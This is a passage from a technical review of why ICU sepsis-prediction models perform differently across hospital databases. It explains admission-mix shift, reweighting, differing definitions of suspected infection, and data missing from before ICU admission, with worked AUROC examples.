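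Whether this produces covariate shift or concept shift depends on the model's inputs. Write *a* for the admission type and X for the other inputs. Suppose that P(Y | X, *a*), the risk for a patient with given readings and a given admission type, is the same at both hospitals. If admission type is an input, only the distribution of the inputs differs, which is covariate shift. If it is missing, the model has to learn an average over the types:

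P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, *a*) · P(*a* | X)

where the sum runs over admission types. The second factor is the share of each type among patients with the same readings, and this share depends on the hospital's admission mix. P(Y | X) therefore differs between the hospitals, which is concept shift, even though neither surgical nor medical patients have changed.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a model raises an alarm only when a patient is on both a ventilator and vasopressors. At both hospitals, 3% of surgical patients and 15% of medical patients die. The alarm goes off for 80% of the patients who die in each group, but also for 15% of medical survivors and 40% of surgical survivors, who often receive both treatments as routine care. The hospitals differ only in their admission mix, which is 34% surgical at the source hospital and 72% at the target.

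Overall mortality is an average weighted by the shares of admissions:

Source: 0.34 × 3% + 0.66 × 15% = 10.9%

Target: 0.72 × 3% + 0.28 × 15% = 6.4%

The false-positive rate counts only survivors, so its weights are shares of survivors. Surgical patients make up 37% of survivors at the source and 75% at the target:

Source: 0.37 × 40% + 0.63 × 15% = 24%

Target: 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 15% = 34%

| | Surgical patients | Medical patients | All, source | All, target |
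|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 3% | 15% | 10.9% | 6.4% |
| False-positive rate | 40% | 15% | 24% | 34% |
| Risk of death after an alarm | 6% | 48% | 29% | 14% |
| AUROC | 0.700 | 0.825 | 0.779 | 0.732 |

The model performs exactly as it did before within each group. But a hospital that looked only at the last two columns might conclude that it had stopped working properly, because false alarms have become more common and the share of alarms followed by a death has halved.

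The third row also shows the concept shift. A model trained at the source hospital learns that a patient on both treatments has a 29% risk of death. The correct figure at the target hospital is 14%, so the model overestimates the risk there. If the developers add admission type as a second input, the model learns risks of 6% for surgical patients and 48% for medical patients, which are correct at both hospitals.

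Adding admission type to a model helps only if it is available when the model makes a prediction. MIT's description of the eICU tables lists a column for the minutes between unit admission and entry of the admission diagnosis. In the demo data from PhysioNet, this delay is 162 minutes for one patient and 944 minutes, almost 16 hours, for another. Researchers who treat admission type as known from the first hour would therefore overestimate how well such a model works in practice.

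### Why the overall AUROC moves

AUROC compares a patient who died with one who survived, and the two can come from different groups. The overall figure is therefore not an average of the surgical and medical AUROCs. Write d for a group's share of all deaths, s for its share of all survivors, and A(g, h) for the probability that the model ranks a patient from group g who died above a survivor from group h. Then

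overall AUROC = Σ d(g) · s(h) · A(g, h)

where the sum covers all four pairings of surgical and medical patients.

In the example, the alarm catches the same share of deaths among surgical and medical patients. The model's accuracy in ranking a patient who died above one who survived therefore depends only on the survivor's group. Counting ties as half correct, the model ranks 70% of pairs correctly when the survivor is a surgical patient and 82.5% when the survivor is a medical patient. AUROC therefore falls by 0.047 when surgical patients go from 37% to 75% of survivors.

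A model trained at the target with the same single input would also have an AUROC of 0.732, so there is no transfer gap. Retraining would correct the predicted risks but would not improve the ranking of patients. Adding admission type as an input would raise the AUROC at the target to about 0.83.

Pairs of one surgical and one medical patient make up 39% of all pairs at the source and 58% at the target. Overall AUROC can therefore change between the two even if the model ranks patients within each group equally well at both. If a model gives medical patients higher scores than surgical ones, and medical patients die more often, it ranks many of the mixed pairs correctly just by distinguishing the groups. Such a model could have a high overall AUROC and still be of little use to a doctor deciding which of two surgical patients to see first.

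### Stratifying and reweighting

Analysts can check for this problem by evaluating the frozen model separately for elective surgical, emergency surgical and medical patients at each hospital. If each group's AUROC, calibration and false-positive rate are about the same at both hospitals, a change in the overall results probably comes from the mix of admissions. If a group's results differ between hospitals, something other than the mix has changed too.

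Elective and emergency surgery are worth separating because emergency surgical patients are closer to medical patients in how often they are admitted for sepsis. In the Williams data, sepsis accounted for 37% of emergency surgical admissions, 47% of medical admissions and no elective surgical admissions. The 2021 ricu dictionary has only three categories (medical, surgical and other), so analysts who want the finer split need the original records.

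Reweighting then estimates how much of the overall change the mix accounts for. Each patient in the held-out source data gets a weight equal to the target share of their admission type divided by the source share. In the example, these weights are

Surgical: 0.72 / 0.34 = 2.12

Medical: 0.28 / 0.66 = 0.42

Out of 1,000 source patients, the 340 surgical patients are weighted to count as 720 and the 660 medical patients as 280. With these weights, mortality is 6.4%, the false-positive rate is 34% and the AUROC is 0.732. These figures match the target's, so the mix of surgical and medical admissions explains the whole change.

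The match will rarely be this exact in real data. If the target's false-positive rate were 40%, the mix would account for the rise from 24% to 34%, and the other 6 percentage points would need another explanation. Formal attribution methods extend this reasoning to several causes at once.

Reweighting makes the estimates less precise because the results depend more heavily on fewer patients. A common approximation for the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. By this measure, the 1,000 weighted patients are roughly as informative as 610 unweighted ones. Reweighting also can't replace patients who are missing from the data. Salzburg's database leaves out a medical ICU, and giving more weight to the medical patients it contains would help only if they resemble the ones it omits.

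### Surgical patients in Amsterdam and Boston

Moor and colleagues harmonised four databases and found that sepsis models trained and tested on the same database did best in Amsterdam. They suspected that Amsterdam's large share of surgical patients was responsible. They scored the model trained on Amsterdam data separately on surgical and medical patients, both in Amsterdam and in MIMIC-III.

The model did better on surgical patients in Amsterdam, so the admission mix helps explain the high score. But it did not do better on surgical patients in Boston, which means a hospital can't predict a model's performance from its share of surgical patients alone.

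The surgical groups probably differ between the two hospitals. Heart surgery dominates the Amsterdam group, while the Boston group, if the team used ricu's 2021 rule, includes anyone under a surgical service. The model was also trained on Amsterdam patients, so the experiment mixes the effect of surgery with the effect of transfer to another hospital. Scoring a Boston-trained model on the same four groups would help to separate the two. The Amsterdam test set was a tenth of the data and had only about 240 medical stays, few of them with sepsis.

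The scoring method may also have contributed. Moor's peak-type evaluation favours patients with short stays, and surgical patients in Amsterdam often leave within about a day. When Rockenschaub's team later scored sepsis models hour by hour, each on the database it was trained on, the Amsterdam model ranked only third of four. The two studies also differ in other ways, including how they define suspected infection, so the scoring method is only a possible explanation.

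### From general to specialised ICUs

A transfer between units of the same hospital can show the effect of different patients more clearly, because much of the equipment and record-keeping stays the same. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) studied such a transfer in MIMIC-III in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*. They point out that more than half of US hospitals with intensive care have a single unit for all critically ill patients, and that APACHE II, an established risk score, works less well for patients with heart disease.

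The source data came from 17,641 patients in the medical, surgical and trauma ICUs, which the team called generalist. The target data came from 10,442 patients in two specialised heart units, one for recovery from cardiac surgery and one for coronary care. Both groups include surgical and medical patients, so the comparison does not separate the two. A neural network used data from the first 24 hours to predict whether a patient would stay longer than three days. Its 59,351 input features included treatments but not the reason for admission.

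The team checked whether the model was equally accurate for different groups of patients. Accuracy varied by about 7 percentage points between age groups in both sets of units, but patients aged 45 to 64 had worse predictions than other ages in the general units and better ones in the heart units. Comparing only the size of the age gap would miss this change. The gap between men and women grew from 1 to 2.7 points.

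Schrouff and colleagues then tested which parts of the data differed. They drew a diagram of which variables influence which, starting with age and sex, then earlier illnesses, treatments, measurements and length of stay. For each variable, they reweighted patients so that everything influencing it in the diagram matched between the two sets of units, then tested whether the variable's average still differed. They trained a classifier to predict which set of units a patient came from and used it to get the weights. The method works like reweighting by admission type but can handle many variables at once.

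Patients in the heart units were older, and 65% were men, compared with 50% in the general units. After the team matched patients by age and sex, five of 30 categories of earlier illness still differed, as did treatments. The team found no significant remaining difference in measurements or in the share of long stays. Taken at face value, these results suggest something close to covariate shift, because patients with the same background and treatments had similar chances of a long stay in both types of unit. But the team warns that its tests can miss differences when groups are small. One subgroup, older men with a solid tumour who were receiving vasopressors, had 55 patients in the general units and 16 in the heart units.

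The team thinks that the missing reason for admission explains most of these differences. That is plausible, though a model with so many features, including treatments, can probably infer part of the reason. A model with only a few vital signs would have less information from which to infer it.

The researchers also tried to correct the age differences using source data alone. They adjusted the predictions to equalize error rates across age groups in the general units, which reduced the accuracy gap there from 7 points to 0.8. In the heart units, the same adjustment increased the gap to 11.4 points.

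## Checking how each site defines suspected infection

The sepsis label determines which admitted patients count as cases. Antibiotics and cultures are the usual evidence for suspected infection, but hospitals differ in how they use them and in what they record. Patients with the same illness can therefore be labeled septic at one site and not at another.

### The standard rule

The usual rule comes from the work behind the 2016 Sepsis-3 definition and pairs an antibiotic with a culture. Moor and colleagues applied it in four steps:

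1. Find the times when the patient received antibiotics and the times when staff took a culture.
2. If the antibiotic came first, look for a culture within the next 24 hours. If the culture came first, look for an antibiotic within the next 72 hours.
3. Take the earlier of the two times as the time of suspected infection.
4. Check for a SOFA rise of at least 2 points between 48 hours before that time and 24 hours after it. If there is one, the patient has sepsis.

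Suppose staff take a blood culture at 08:00 on Monday and start antibiotics 60 hours later, at 20:00 on Wednesday. The patient is recorded as having a suspected infection from Monday morning. If the antibiotics had come first and the culture 60 hours later, the patient would not be recorded as having one. The culture's result doesn't matter, so a patient whose cultures are all negative can still count as septic.

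These time limits are still widely used. *A framework and analytical exploration for a data-driven update* applied them to data from MIMIC-IV, Amsterdam and Salzburg, and *A Comparative Evaluation of SIRS, NEWS2, SOFA, and the Novel SOFA-2 Score* applied them to emergency patients in Chongqing. The standard rule leaves several choices open, so two teams can follow it and still label patients differently.

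Definitions of suspected infection differ in how much antibiotic treatment they require. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* (Cohen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) requires at least two doses within 96 hours, which leaves out one-off preventive doses. *The influence of gender on the epidemiology of and outcome from sepsis* excludes single doses given in the operating room. The much stricter definition in *Applying artificial neural network for early detection of sepsis* requires a culture and at least 72 consecutive hours of intravenous antibiotics.

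Researchers also choose which cultures count towards suspected infection. Cohen and colleagues used only blood cultures in their main analysis of MIMIC-III. When they added cultures of other samples, the AUROC of their best model fell from 0.832 to 0.816 under one definition of onset. Changing only the event that marks the onset of sepsis moved AUROC by up to 0.06, about as much as changing the type of model.

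Errors in code and storage can also change the label. Published code for MIMIC-III accepted a culture at any time after an antibiotic instead of within 24 hours. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) corrected this, which reduced the cohort only from 11,791 to 11,705. Missing cultures could have a larger effect. *Prediction of Sepsis in the Intensive Care Unit* reports that version 1.3 of MIMIC-III contained too few negative cultures. A patient whose cultures were all negative and all missing from the database would lose the label.

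### Substitutes where cultures are missing

Moor and colleagues identified suspected infection by repeated antibiotic doses in HiRID and eICU, where cultures are missing or rare. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do and colleagues used a similar approach for BerlinICU, which also has no cultures. They required antibiotics at least once every 24 hours for at least three days, and dated the suspicion from the start of treatment.

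Amsterdam's database contains cultures, but Williams and colleagues followed a British study that didn't require them. They looked for a new course of antibiotics or an escalation of an existing one, with at least one of the drugs given intravenously. To define escalation, they used a published ranking of antibiotics from 1 (narrow spectrum) to 4 (restricted use). Treatment escalates if the highest rank among the patient's antibiotics, or the number of drugs at that rank, goes up from one 24-hour period to the next.

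| Rule | Databases | Evidence of suspected infection |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV, Amsterdam, Salzburg | An antibiotic and a culture within the time limits |
| Repeated antibiotics | HiRID, eICU | Several antibiotic doses |
| Three-day | BerlinICU | Antibiotics every day for at least three days |
| Escalation | Amsterdam (Williams) | A new or stronger course, after removing preventive drugs |

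Labels that share a description such as "antibiotics only" can still be very different. Moor's team and Rockenschaub's team both inferred infection in HiRID from antibiotics alone, but Moor's team found sepsis in 10,170 of 27,278 stays (37%) and Rockenschaub's in 1,986 of 29,894 (6.6%).

The teams' different exclusions can't explain most of the gap. Rockenschaub's team removed patients whose sepsis began in the first six hours, while Moor's team used a four-hour cutoff. In Rockenschaub's study, this step and the removal of cases that began outside the ICU took out only about 2,400 stays. The two labels must therefore have differed considerably, either in how much antibiotic treatment they required or in how the teams calculated the SOFA rise.

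A lack of sepsis cases can also mean that a hospital didn't record the necessary data. Rockenschaub and colleagues excluded 80 of the 208 hospitals in eICU because none of their patients met the study's definition of sepsis. Moor and colleagues excluded every eICU hospital where fewer than 15% of patients had sepsis, because many of the patients counted as not having sepsis there probably had it but were missing data. This is reasonable, but it could also remove hospitals where sepsis really is uncommon.

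### Testing the overlap between rules

Moor and colleagues tested their substitute on the two databases where they could apply both rules. They measured the overlap between the rules with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of patients who meet both rules divided by the number who meet at least one. It is 1 if the same patients meet both rules and 0 if no patient does.

| Patients | Jaccard similarity |
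|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 0.69 |
| Amsterdam, all | 0.42 |
| Amsterdam, non-surgical only | 0.78 |

In Amsterdam, nearly everyone who met the standard rule also met the repeated-antibiotics rule. The similarity of 0.42 is therefore close to the size of the smaller group divided by the size of the larger, so the repeated-antibiotics rule flagged about 1 / 0.42 = 2.4 times as many patients as the standard rule. More than half of the patients it flagged had no culture close enough in time to an antibiotic.

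Moor and colleagues attribute this to surgery. Surgical patients often receive antibiotics to prevent infection, and staff have no reason to take a culture unless they suspect an infection. A rule that requires a culture leaves these patients out, but a rule based on repeated doses includes them. Most Amsterdam admissions were surgical, so the two rules disagreed about a large share of patients. Among non-surgical patients, antibiotics more often meant that a doctor suspected infection, and the rules agreed more closely than they did in Boston.

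The SOFA criterion does little to correct the error, because routine organ support after heart surgery raises the score. If analysts assume a score of zero before admission, many of these patients meet the criterion on arrival, and only the infection rule keeps them from counting as septic.

The overlap test doesn't compare timing, so two rules could flag the same patients days apart and still show perfect agreement. It also uses databases that contain culture data, but the substitute is needed where there is none. In HiRID, which lacks admission types, researchers can't identify the non-surgical patients.

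A simpler check is to compare the share of patients on antibiotics with the share who have a suspected infection. These figures are from Moor's final sample, which excludes patients with early sepsis.

| Database | Rule | On antibiotics | Suspected infection | Treated patients who count as suspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Standard | 70% | 10% | 15% |
| MIMIC-III | Standard | 59% | 45% | 76% |
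| eICU | Repeated antibiotics | 38% | 17% | 45% |
| HiRID | Repeated antibiotics | 63% | 56% | 88% |

Similar shares of patients received antibiotics in Amsterdam and Bern, but a treated patient was about six times as likely to count as having a suspected infection in Bern. Some of this difference may be real, but if Bern's surgeons used preventive antibiotics as often as Amsterdam's, many of Bern's cases would be patients recovering normally from surgery. The two databases that share the standard rule also differ, at 15% and 76%, so using the same rule doesn't guarantee comparable labels.

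### Preventive antibiotics in Amsterdam

Amsterdam's ICU gives antibiotics to many patients who show no sign of infection. This practice, called selective digestive decontamination, is meant to prevent infections by microbes from the digestive tract. According to *Sepsis-3 criteria in AmsterdamUMCdb* (Edinburgh, Eglen and colleagues, 2022), everyone expected to stay at least a day or two receives 16 doses of cefotaxime over four days. If doctors suspect an infection during that time, they replace cefotaxime with ceftriaxone, which acts against a similar range of bacteria.

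In Amsterdam, the switch from one drug to the other is therefore better evidence of suspected infection than the start of treatment. An analyst who didn't know the local protocol would see no reason to treat the two drugs differently.

Williams and colleagues accounted for the protocol by ignoring cefotaxime during the first four days. If it continued for longer, they assumed that doctors had suspected an infection at some point in those four days and forgotten to switch drugs. They couldn't tell when the suspicion arose, so for these patients they accepted a SOFA rise between any two consecutive days in that period.

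They also treated the following as preventive:

- any antibiotic in the first 24 hours after elective surgery
- vancomycin on any day after heart surgery
- erythromycin at a low dose (250 mg four times a day)
- cefazolin at any time

Because of these exclusions, none of the 7,397 elective surgical admissions counted as septic on arrival, though some of those patients may have been infected. If someone arrived from planned surgery with an infection, the rule would have classified the first day's treatment as preventive. The exclusions probably miss few real cases compared with the number of false ones they prevent, but nobody can estimate how many from the labels alone.

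The team then repeated the analysis, also requiring a culture within the same 24 hours as the antibiotic. The share of emergency admissions with sepsis fell sharply.

| Emergency admissions | Antibiotics only | Antibiotics and a culture |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis without shock | 30.2% | 11.4% |
| Septic shock | 15.2% | 8.6% |

The requirement reduced cases of sepsis without shock by 62% and septic shock by 43%, so the remaining cases were more severe on average. The standard rule would probably have removed fewer patients, since it allows up to 72 hours when the culture comes first.

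Williams and colleagues suggest that staff may have taken cultures before the patient reached the ICU, a period for which the database has little information, and then had no reason to repeat them. Alternatively, the hospital may take fewer cultures than others do. In the first case, the stricter rule misses patients whose doctors suspected infection and tested for it. They note that an earlier study of MIMIC-III, which also required cultures, found sepsis in 49.1% of patients, compared with about 20% of emergency admissions in their own study.

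Amsterdam's database also included an older definition of sepsis at admission. A patient met it if the admitting doctor had ticked a sepsis box, if the diagnosis was a severe infection, if the patient received non-preventive antibiotics after surgery, or if staff gave antibiotics and took cultures within six hours of admission. Edinburgh and colleagues compared this definition with their own Sepsis-3 code in 20,091 first admissions. Their code uses nearly the same rule as the Williams study. They found that 2,114 patients met both definitions, 4,319 met only the Sepsis-3 definition, and 838 met only the older one. The Jaccard similarity between these two definitions at the same hospital was therefore 0.29, lower than any in Moor's test.

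### One surgical patient under each rule

A hypothetical patient has planned heart surgery on Monday and arrives in the ICU on a ventilator and vasopressors. Staff give preventive cefotaxime for four days and take no cultures. The patient's SOFA score reaches 6 on the first day, up from an assumed zero before admission, and then falls as the patient recovers.

| Rule | Suspected infection? | Sepsis? |
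|---|---|---|
| Standard | No, because there is no culture | No |
| Repeated antibiotics | Yes | Yes |
| Three-day | Yes, from the first dose | Yes |
| Escalation, without local exclusions | Yes, because the course is new | Yes |
| Escalation, with Amsterdam's exclusions | No | No |

Cohen and colleagues would have excluded the patient before labelling. They left out elective surgical patients, who often receive long preventive courses of antibiotics, and everyone in the heart surgery ICU, where organ support tends to produce false sepsis labels. These exclusions make the labels more accurate, but the study's results don't apply to the excluded patients, who make up a large part of some ICUs.

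Exclusions for early onset can hide the error. If a surgical patient's SOFA score rises within the first four hours, Moor's team and the Berlin team would both remove the patient as someone who already had sepsis on arrival. The data would then be missing a surgical patient instead of containing a false case. If the score rises after six hours, the patient stays in the data as a false case, and a model that predicts sepsis for that patient is counted as correct.

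Now suppose the patient develops pneumonia on Wednesday. Staff take a culture and switch to ceftriaxone, and the SOFA score rises by 2 points. Both the standard rule and Amsterdam's version now identify sepsis on Wednesday. The three-day rule still dates the suspicion from Monday's first dose, so its window closes on Tuesday, before the pneumonia begins. It labels the patient as septic, but two days too early and for the wrong reason. A model's alarm on Tuesday night would therefore count as a useful warning under the standard rule but a late one under the three-day rule.

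### Antibiotics in Boston and Berlin

In Berlin, Do and colleagues tested models trained on MIMIC-IV labels based on the standard rule, but scored them against labels based on the three-day rule. The study's figures on antibiotic use give some idea of how much the two rules differ.

| | Any antibiotics | Antibiotics for at least 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, sepsis | 100% | 74% |
| MIMIC-IV, no sepsis | 67% | 5% |
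| BerlinICU, sepsis | 100% | 100% |
| BerlinICU, no sepsis | 50% | 3% |

About a quarter of Boston's sepsis cases, 970 of 3,730, had less than three days of antibiotics and would not have counted as sepsis in Berlin. In some of these cases, doctors probably stopped treatment after ruling out infection. Other patients may have died or left the hospital before completing three days. As Do and colleagues describe it, the three-day rule makes no exception for death, so someone who died of septic shock on the second day would count as a patient without sepsis.

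Short stays could cause a similar problem in databases that cover only the ICU. In Amsterdam, 1,929 of the 4,911 admissions with sepsis on arrival left the ICU within four days while still on antibiotics. At least three quarters of them stayed for 48 hours or less, so their ICU records couldn't contain three days of antibiotics even if treatment continued on the ward.

Berlin's definition could also count more patients as septic. In Boston, 3,454 patients without sepsis had at least three days of antibiotics, and those with a SOFA rise at the right time would count as septic in Berlin. Do and colleagues acknowledge that their substitute may make the labels less specific by counting more patients without sepsis as cases.

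Applying the Berlin rule to the Boston data probably wouldn't raise Boston's sepsis rate from 5.6% to Berlin's 10.3%, though. Only 9.3% of the Boston stays had three days of antibiotics, which sets an upper limit on the rate under that rule. The limit is approximate because a new rule would also change which patients the team excluded for early onset. So Berlin's higher rate probably reflects differences in patients or treatment as well as in the label.

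### One model under three definitions

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) show in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* how much the definition alone can change a model's results. They tested a commercial model from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in the Boston area. The hospitals had trained it on about 250,000 of their own patient visits from 2023, using Sepsis-3 labels. In 2024 the model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes, and staff could not see the scores. The study covers 198,494 visits. Most of these patients went home from the emergency department, so the population is much broader than an ICU's.

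The team scored the same predictions against three definitions, each designed for a different purpose:

- Sepsis-3 is the usual choice for research. Its criteria for infection catch more true cases than those of the Adult Sepsis Event, but also more false ones.
- SEP-1 comes from the US government's quality reporting programme for hospitals. It uses older signs of inflammation, such as fever and a fast heart rate, together with organ dysfunction.
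- The Adult Sepsis Event (ASE) comes from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which uses it to track sepsis nationally. It requires sustained antibiotic treatment as well as organ dysfunction.

| | ASE | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| AUROC, all visits | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| AUROC, emergency department only | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| AUROC, admitted from the emergency department | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
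| AUROC, admitted directly | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| AUROC, admitted after an operation | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

The model's overall AUROC varied by 0.09, even though the patients and the predictions were the same. That is about half the fall between Boston and Berlin in the study by Do and colleagues. The model also did better on SEP-1 than on the definition it was trained on, so a high score under a new definition doesn't show that the model suits that definition.

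The differences were greatest after surgery, where AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.91. Of the 9,704 patients admitted after an operation, 199 had sepsis according to the ASE and 210 according to Sepsis-3. The counts are almost equal, but the AUROCs are 0.60 and 0.84, so the two definitions must have selected different patients, different onset times or both, which a hospital could not detect by comparing only the number of cases.

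Overall AUROC also makes ranking patients who stay in hospital look easier than it is. Under the ASE, only 6 of the 135,163 patients who went home from the emergency department had sepsis. They are easy to rank below the inpatients, which helps raise the overall AUROC to 0.85, although no group of inpatients exceeds 0.69. Location matters similarly under Sepsis-3, where the AUROC for individual predictions of sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in the ICU.

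Timing probably explains part of the gap between the definitions. For the results by visit, the team used each patient's highest score before the onset of sepsis, or before discharge if there was none. The median time from arrival to onset was 1.7 hours under the ASE, 4.1 under Sepsis-3 and 5.8 under SEP-1, and the AUROCs rose in the same order. A later onset gives a septic patient more chances to reach a high score. When the team evaluated individual predictions instead, the gap between SEP-1 and Sepsis-3 shrank from 0.05 to 0.02.

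Metrics that depend on how common sepsis is can rank the definitions differently. The team also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the share of alarms that are correct at each level of sensitivity. It was highest for Sepsis-3 (0.24), followed by SEP-1 (0.16) and the ASE (0.11). But random guessing would score about the same as the sepsis rate, which is highest under Sepsis-3. Relative to guessing, the model did best on SEP-1, at about 13 times the random score, compared with 8 times for Sepsis-3 and 6 times for the ASE.

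Labels based on treatment also raise the concern that a model might learn to detect what doctors have already done. Dutta and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only predictions from before certain orders. Under Sepsis-3, AUROC didn't fall when they stopped at the first order for blood cultures or for intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they stopped at the first order for a lactate test. Doctors often order lactate tests when they are worried about sepsis, so some of the model's apparent skill may depend on doctors having already noticed a problem.

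### Why changing the inputs can't repair the label

In the earlier notation, where Y is the recorded label and y* is whether the patient truly has sepsis, the probability of a sepsis label for given inputs is

P(Y = 1 | X) = P(Y = 1 | X, y* = 1) · P(y* = 1 | X) + P(Y = 1 | X, y* = 0) · P(y* = 0 | X)

The first term covers true cases that the rule catches, and the second covers patients without sepsis whom it mislabels as septic. Even if the true risk P(y* | X) is the same at two hospitals, different rules will usually cause concept shift, a difference in P(Y | X) between the hospitals.

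In an invented example, two hospitals each have equal numbers of surgical and medical patients in their ICUs. At both, 5% of surgical patients and 40% of medical patients truly have sepsis. The source hospital's rule uses cultures and labels as septic 80% of patients with sepsis and 2% of those without it. The target hospital's rule uses antibiotics alone. It labels 95% of patients with sepsis as septic, but also 10% of medical patients without sepsis and, because of preventive antibiotics, 60% of surgical patients without sepsis.

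| | Surgical patients | Medical patients |
|---|---|---|
| True sepsis, both hospitals | 5% | 40% |
| Labelled septic, source | 6% | 33% |
| Labelled septic, target | 62% | 44% |

A model trained at the source learns to rank medical patients above surgical ones, which is correct at both hospitals. Its AUROC is 0.75 at each hospital when measured against true sepsis. When measured against the recorded labels, it is 0.72 at the source and 0.41 at the target, which is worse than guessing. An analyst who trusted the labels would conclude that the model had failed at the target.

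Retraining on the target's labels would replace a useful model with one that predicts preventive antibiotics. The new model would rank surgical patients above medical ones. Its AUROC against the labels would rise to 0.59, which would look like an improvement, but its AUROC against true sepsis would fall to 0.25.

In the earlier example of admission mix, adding the type of admission as an input corrected the predicted risks, because each type of patient had the same risk at both hospitals. Here the model already has the type of admission, but the labelled risk within each type differs between the hospitals. More inputs wouldn't help a model trained only at the source, because it would still learn how the source labels its patients. Reweighting doesn't help either, since it changes how much each type of patient counts but not the labels within each type.

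Results from Rockenschaub and colleagues are consistent with this but don't prove it. They tested five methods for helping models generalise, which encourage a model to rely on patterns common to several hospitals. For sepsis on eICU, ordinary training on the combined data gave an AUROC of 0.711, and the five methods gave between 0.596 and 0.714. Two of the four databases used cultures to define infection and two did not, so the common patterns had to predict labels that meant different things. But the methods also brought no consistent benefit for predicting death, which means the same thing in every database.

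Analysts can measure the effect of the label directly if one of the databases has enough data to apply both rules. MIMIC-IV has antibiotics and cultures, so they could relabel its patients with Berlin's three-day rule and score the frozen model against both sets of labels. The inputs and predictions would be identical, and if the analysts also kept the same patients and hours, any change in AUROC would come from the label. The result would apply only to Boston's use of antibiotics, so it couldn't show how the three-day rule would work in a hospital like Amsterdam's, where patients with no sign of infection routinely receive four days of cefotaxime.

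## Checking what was recorded before ICU admission

Under the standard Sepsis-3 rule, the search for a rise in SOFA score begins 48 hours before the suspected infection. If doctors first suspect an infection when the patient arrives in the ICU, the patient spent those 48 hours on a ward, in the emergency department, in an operating theatre or at home. Some databases cover part of that time, and others start at ICU admission. The same patient can therefore have different inputs and a different label depending on when the record begins.

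### What each database holds

| Database | Measurements from before the ICU | Drugs from before the ICU |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | Too little detail to date organ failure | Orders, by date only |
| MIMIC-IV | Laboratory results from the whole hospital stay, and an emergency department module | Orders with times, and confirmed doses once the scanners arrived |
| eICU | Some laboratory results | A list of earlier drugs, at some hospitals |
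| HiRID | None | None |
| AmsterdamUMCdb | A few laboratory results | Very little |
| SICdb | Monitoring and laboratory results from surgery | Drugs given during surgery |

MIMIC-IV has the fullest record of care before ICU admission. Johnson and colleagues included laboratory results from the entire hospital stay, but frequent vital signs only from the ICU. For a patient on a ward, analysts can therefore usually calculate the kidney, liver and clotting scores in SOFA, but not the circulation score. The emergency department module fills part of this gap. It covers 2011 to 2019 (*Pre-existing Proton Pump Inhibitor Treatment and Short-Term Prognosis of Acute Myocardial Infarction*). MIMIC-III has no such module (*A Novel Blood Inflammatory Indicator for Predicting Deterioration Risk*).

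Analysts can easily miss some of these earlier results. According to MIT's documentation, about 1.2 million laboratory results in MIMIC-IV date from a hospital stay but lack that stay's identifier, so analysts have to match them by patient and time. They also have to choose between the time a sample was taken and the time its result arrived, since the patient may have moved from the ward to the ICU in between. MIMIC-IV stores both times for laboratory results, but MIMIC-III stores only the time the sample was taken.

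eICU records times relative to unit admission, so earlier results have negative times. The demo data from PhysioNet include a blood test from 660 minutes (11 hours) before admission. A separate table lists drugs that patients took before the ICU, but Pollard and colleagues report that it is empty for 41% of hospitals and covers fewer than a fifth of stays at another 25%. A patient with no entry may have taken no drugs, or staff may not have filled in the list.

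HiRID's records start at ICU admission, as Faltys, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) explain in *HiRID, a high time-resolution ICU dataset*. The dataset also has no patient identifiers, so researchers can't look up a patient's earlier stays.

Williams and colleagues report that Amsterdam's data also run from ICU admission to discharge, but some data predate admission. The sample output that Edinburgh and colleagues published with their code lists four admissions, all with some SOFA components from one to three days before the ICU stay. On each of those days, however, at least half of the six organ systems have no score, so there is too little data for a usable starting score.

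Salzburg's database is unusual because it includes data from the operating theatre. Rodemund and colleagues combined preparation for surgery, the operation and the ICU stay into a single case, and the ICUOffset field gives the time the patient entered the ICU.

### Filling the first hours

A new ICU patient has no laboratory results until the first samples come back, unless the database includes earlier ones. The comparison models in *Missingness-Aware Prior-Data Fitted Network for Irregular Clinical Time-Series* (2026) fill the gap with the average from the MIMIC-III training data, even when applied to eICU, and so treat an unmeasured patient as being as ill as the average ICU patient. *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (2019), which uses Bern's data, fills in a normal value instead, which treats the patient as healthy.

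Either method can work at the hospital where the model was trained, because the model also learns the risk for patients who have no result yet. That risk may differ at another hospital.

In a hypothetical example, a source database includes ward results, so 90% of patients have a creatinine value (a measure of kidney function) in their first hour. The other 10% are mostly young people who came straight to the ICU after an overdose, and only 2% of them die. The target hospital has the same mix of patients, but its database starts at ICU admission, so nobody has a creatinine value in the first hour. A model that learned to link a missing creatinine value with a 2% risk of death would predict that risk for every patient there, although 10% of them die.

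This is concept shift, because the same input (no result yet) goes with a different risk. The error shrinks as laboratory results arrive, so analysts can look for it by checking calibration for each hour after admission. If calibration is poor for the first few hours and then improves, missing earlier data are a likely cause. A single calibration figure for the whole stay would hide this pattern, especially if most patients stay for several days.

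### Treatment before the first reading

Many models use data from the first 24 hours in the ICU, but patients arrive there at different points in their illness. Some hospitals stabilise patients with septic shock in the emergency department, while others send them straight to the ICU. After stabilisation, a patient's first ICU blood pressure reading follows hours of treatment, so the patient looks less ill. Researchers who study severity scores call the resulting error lead-time bias.

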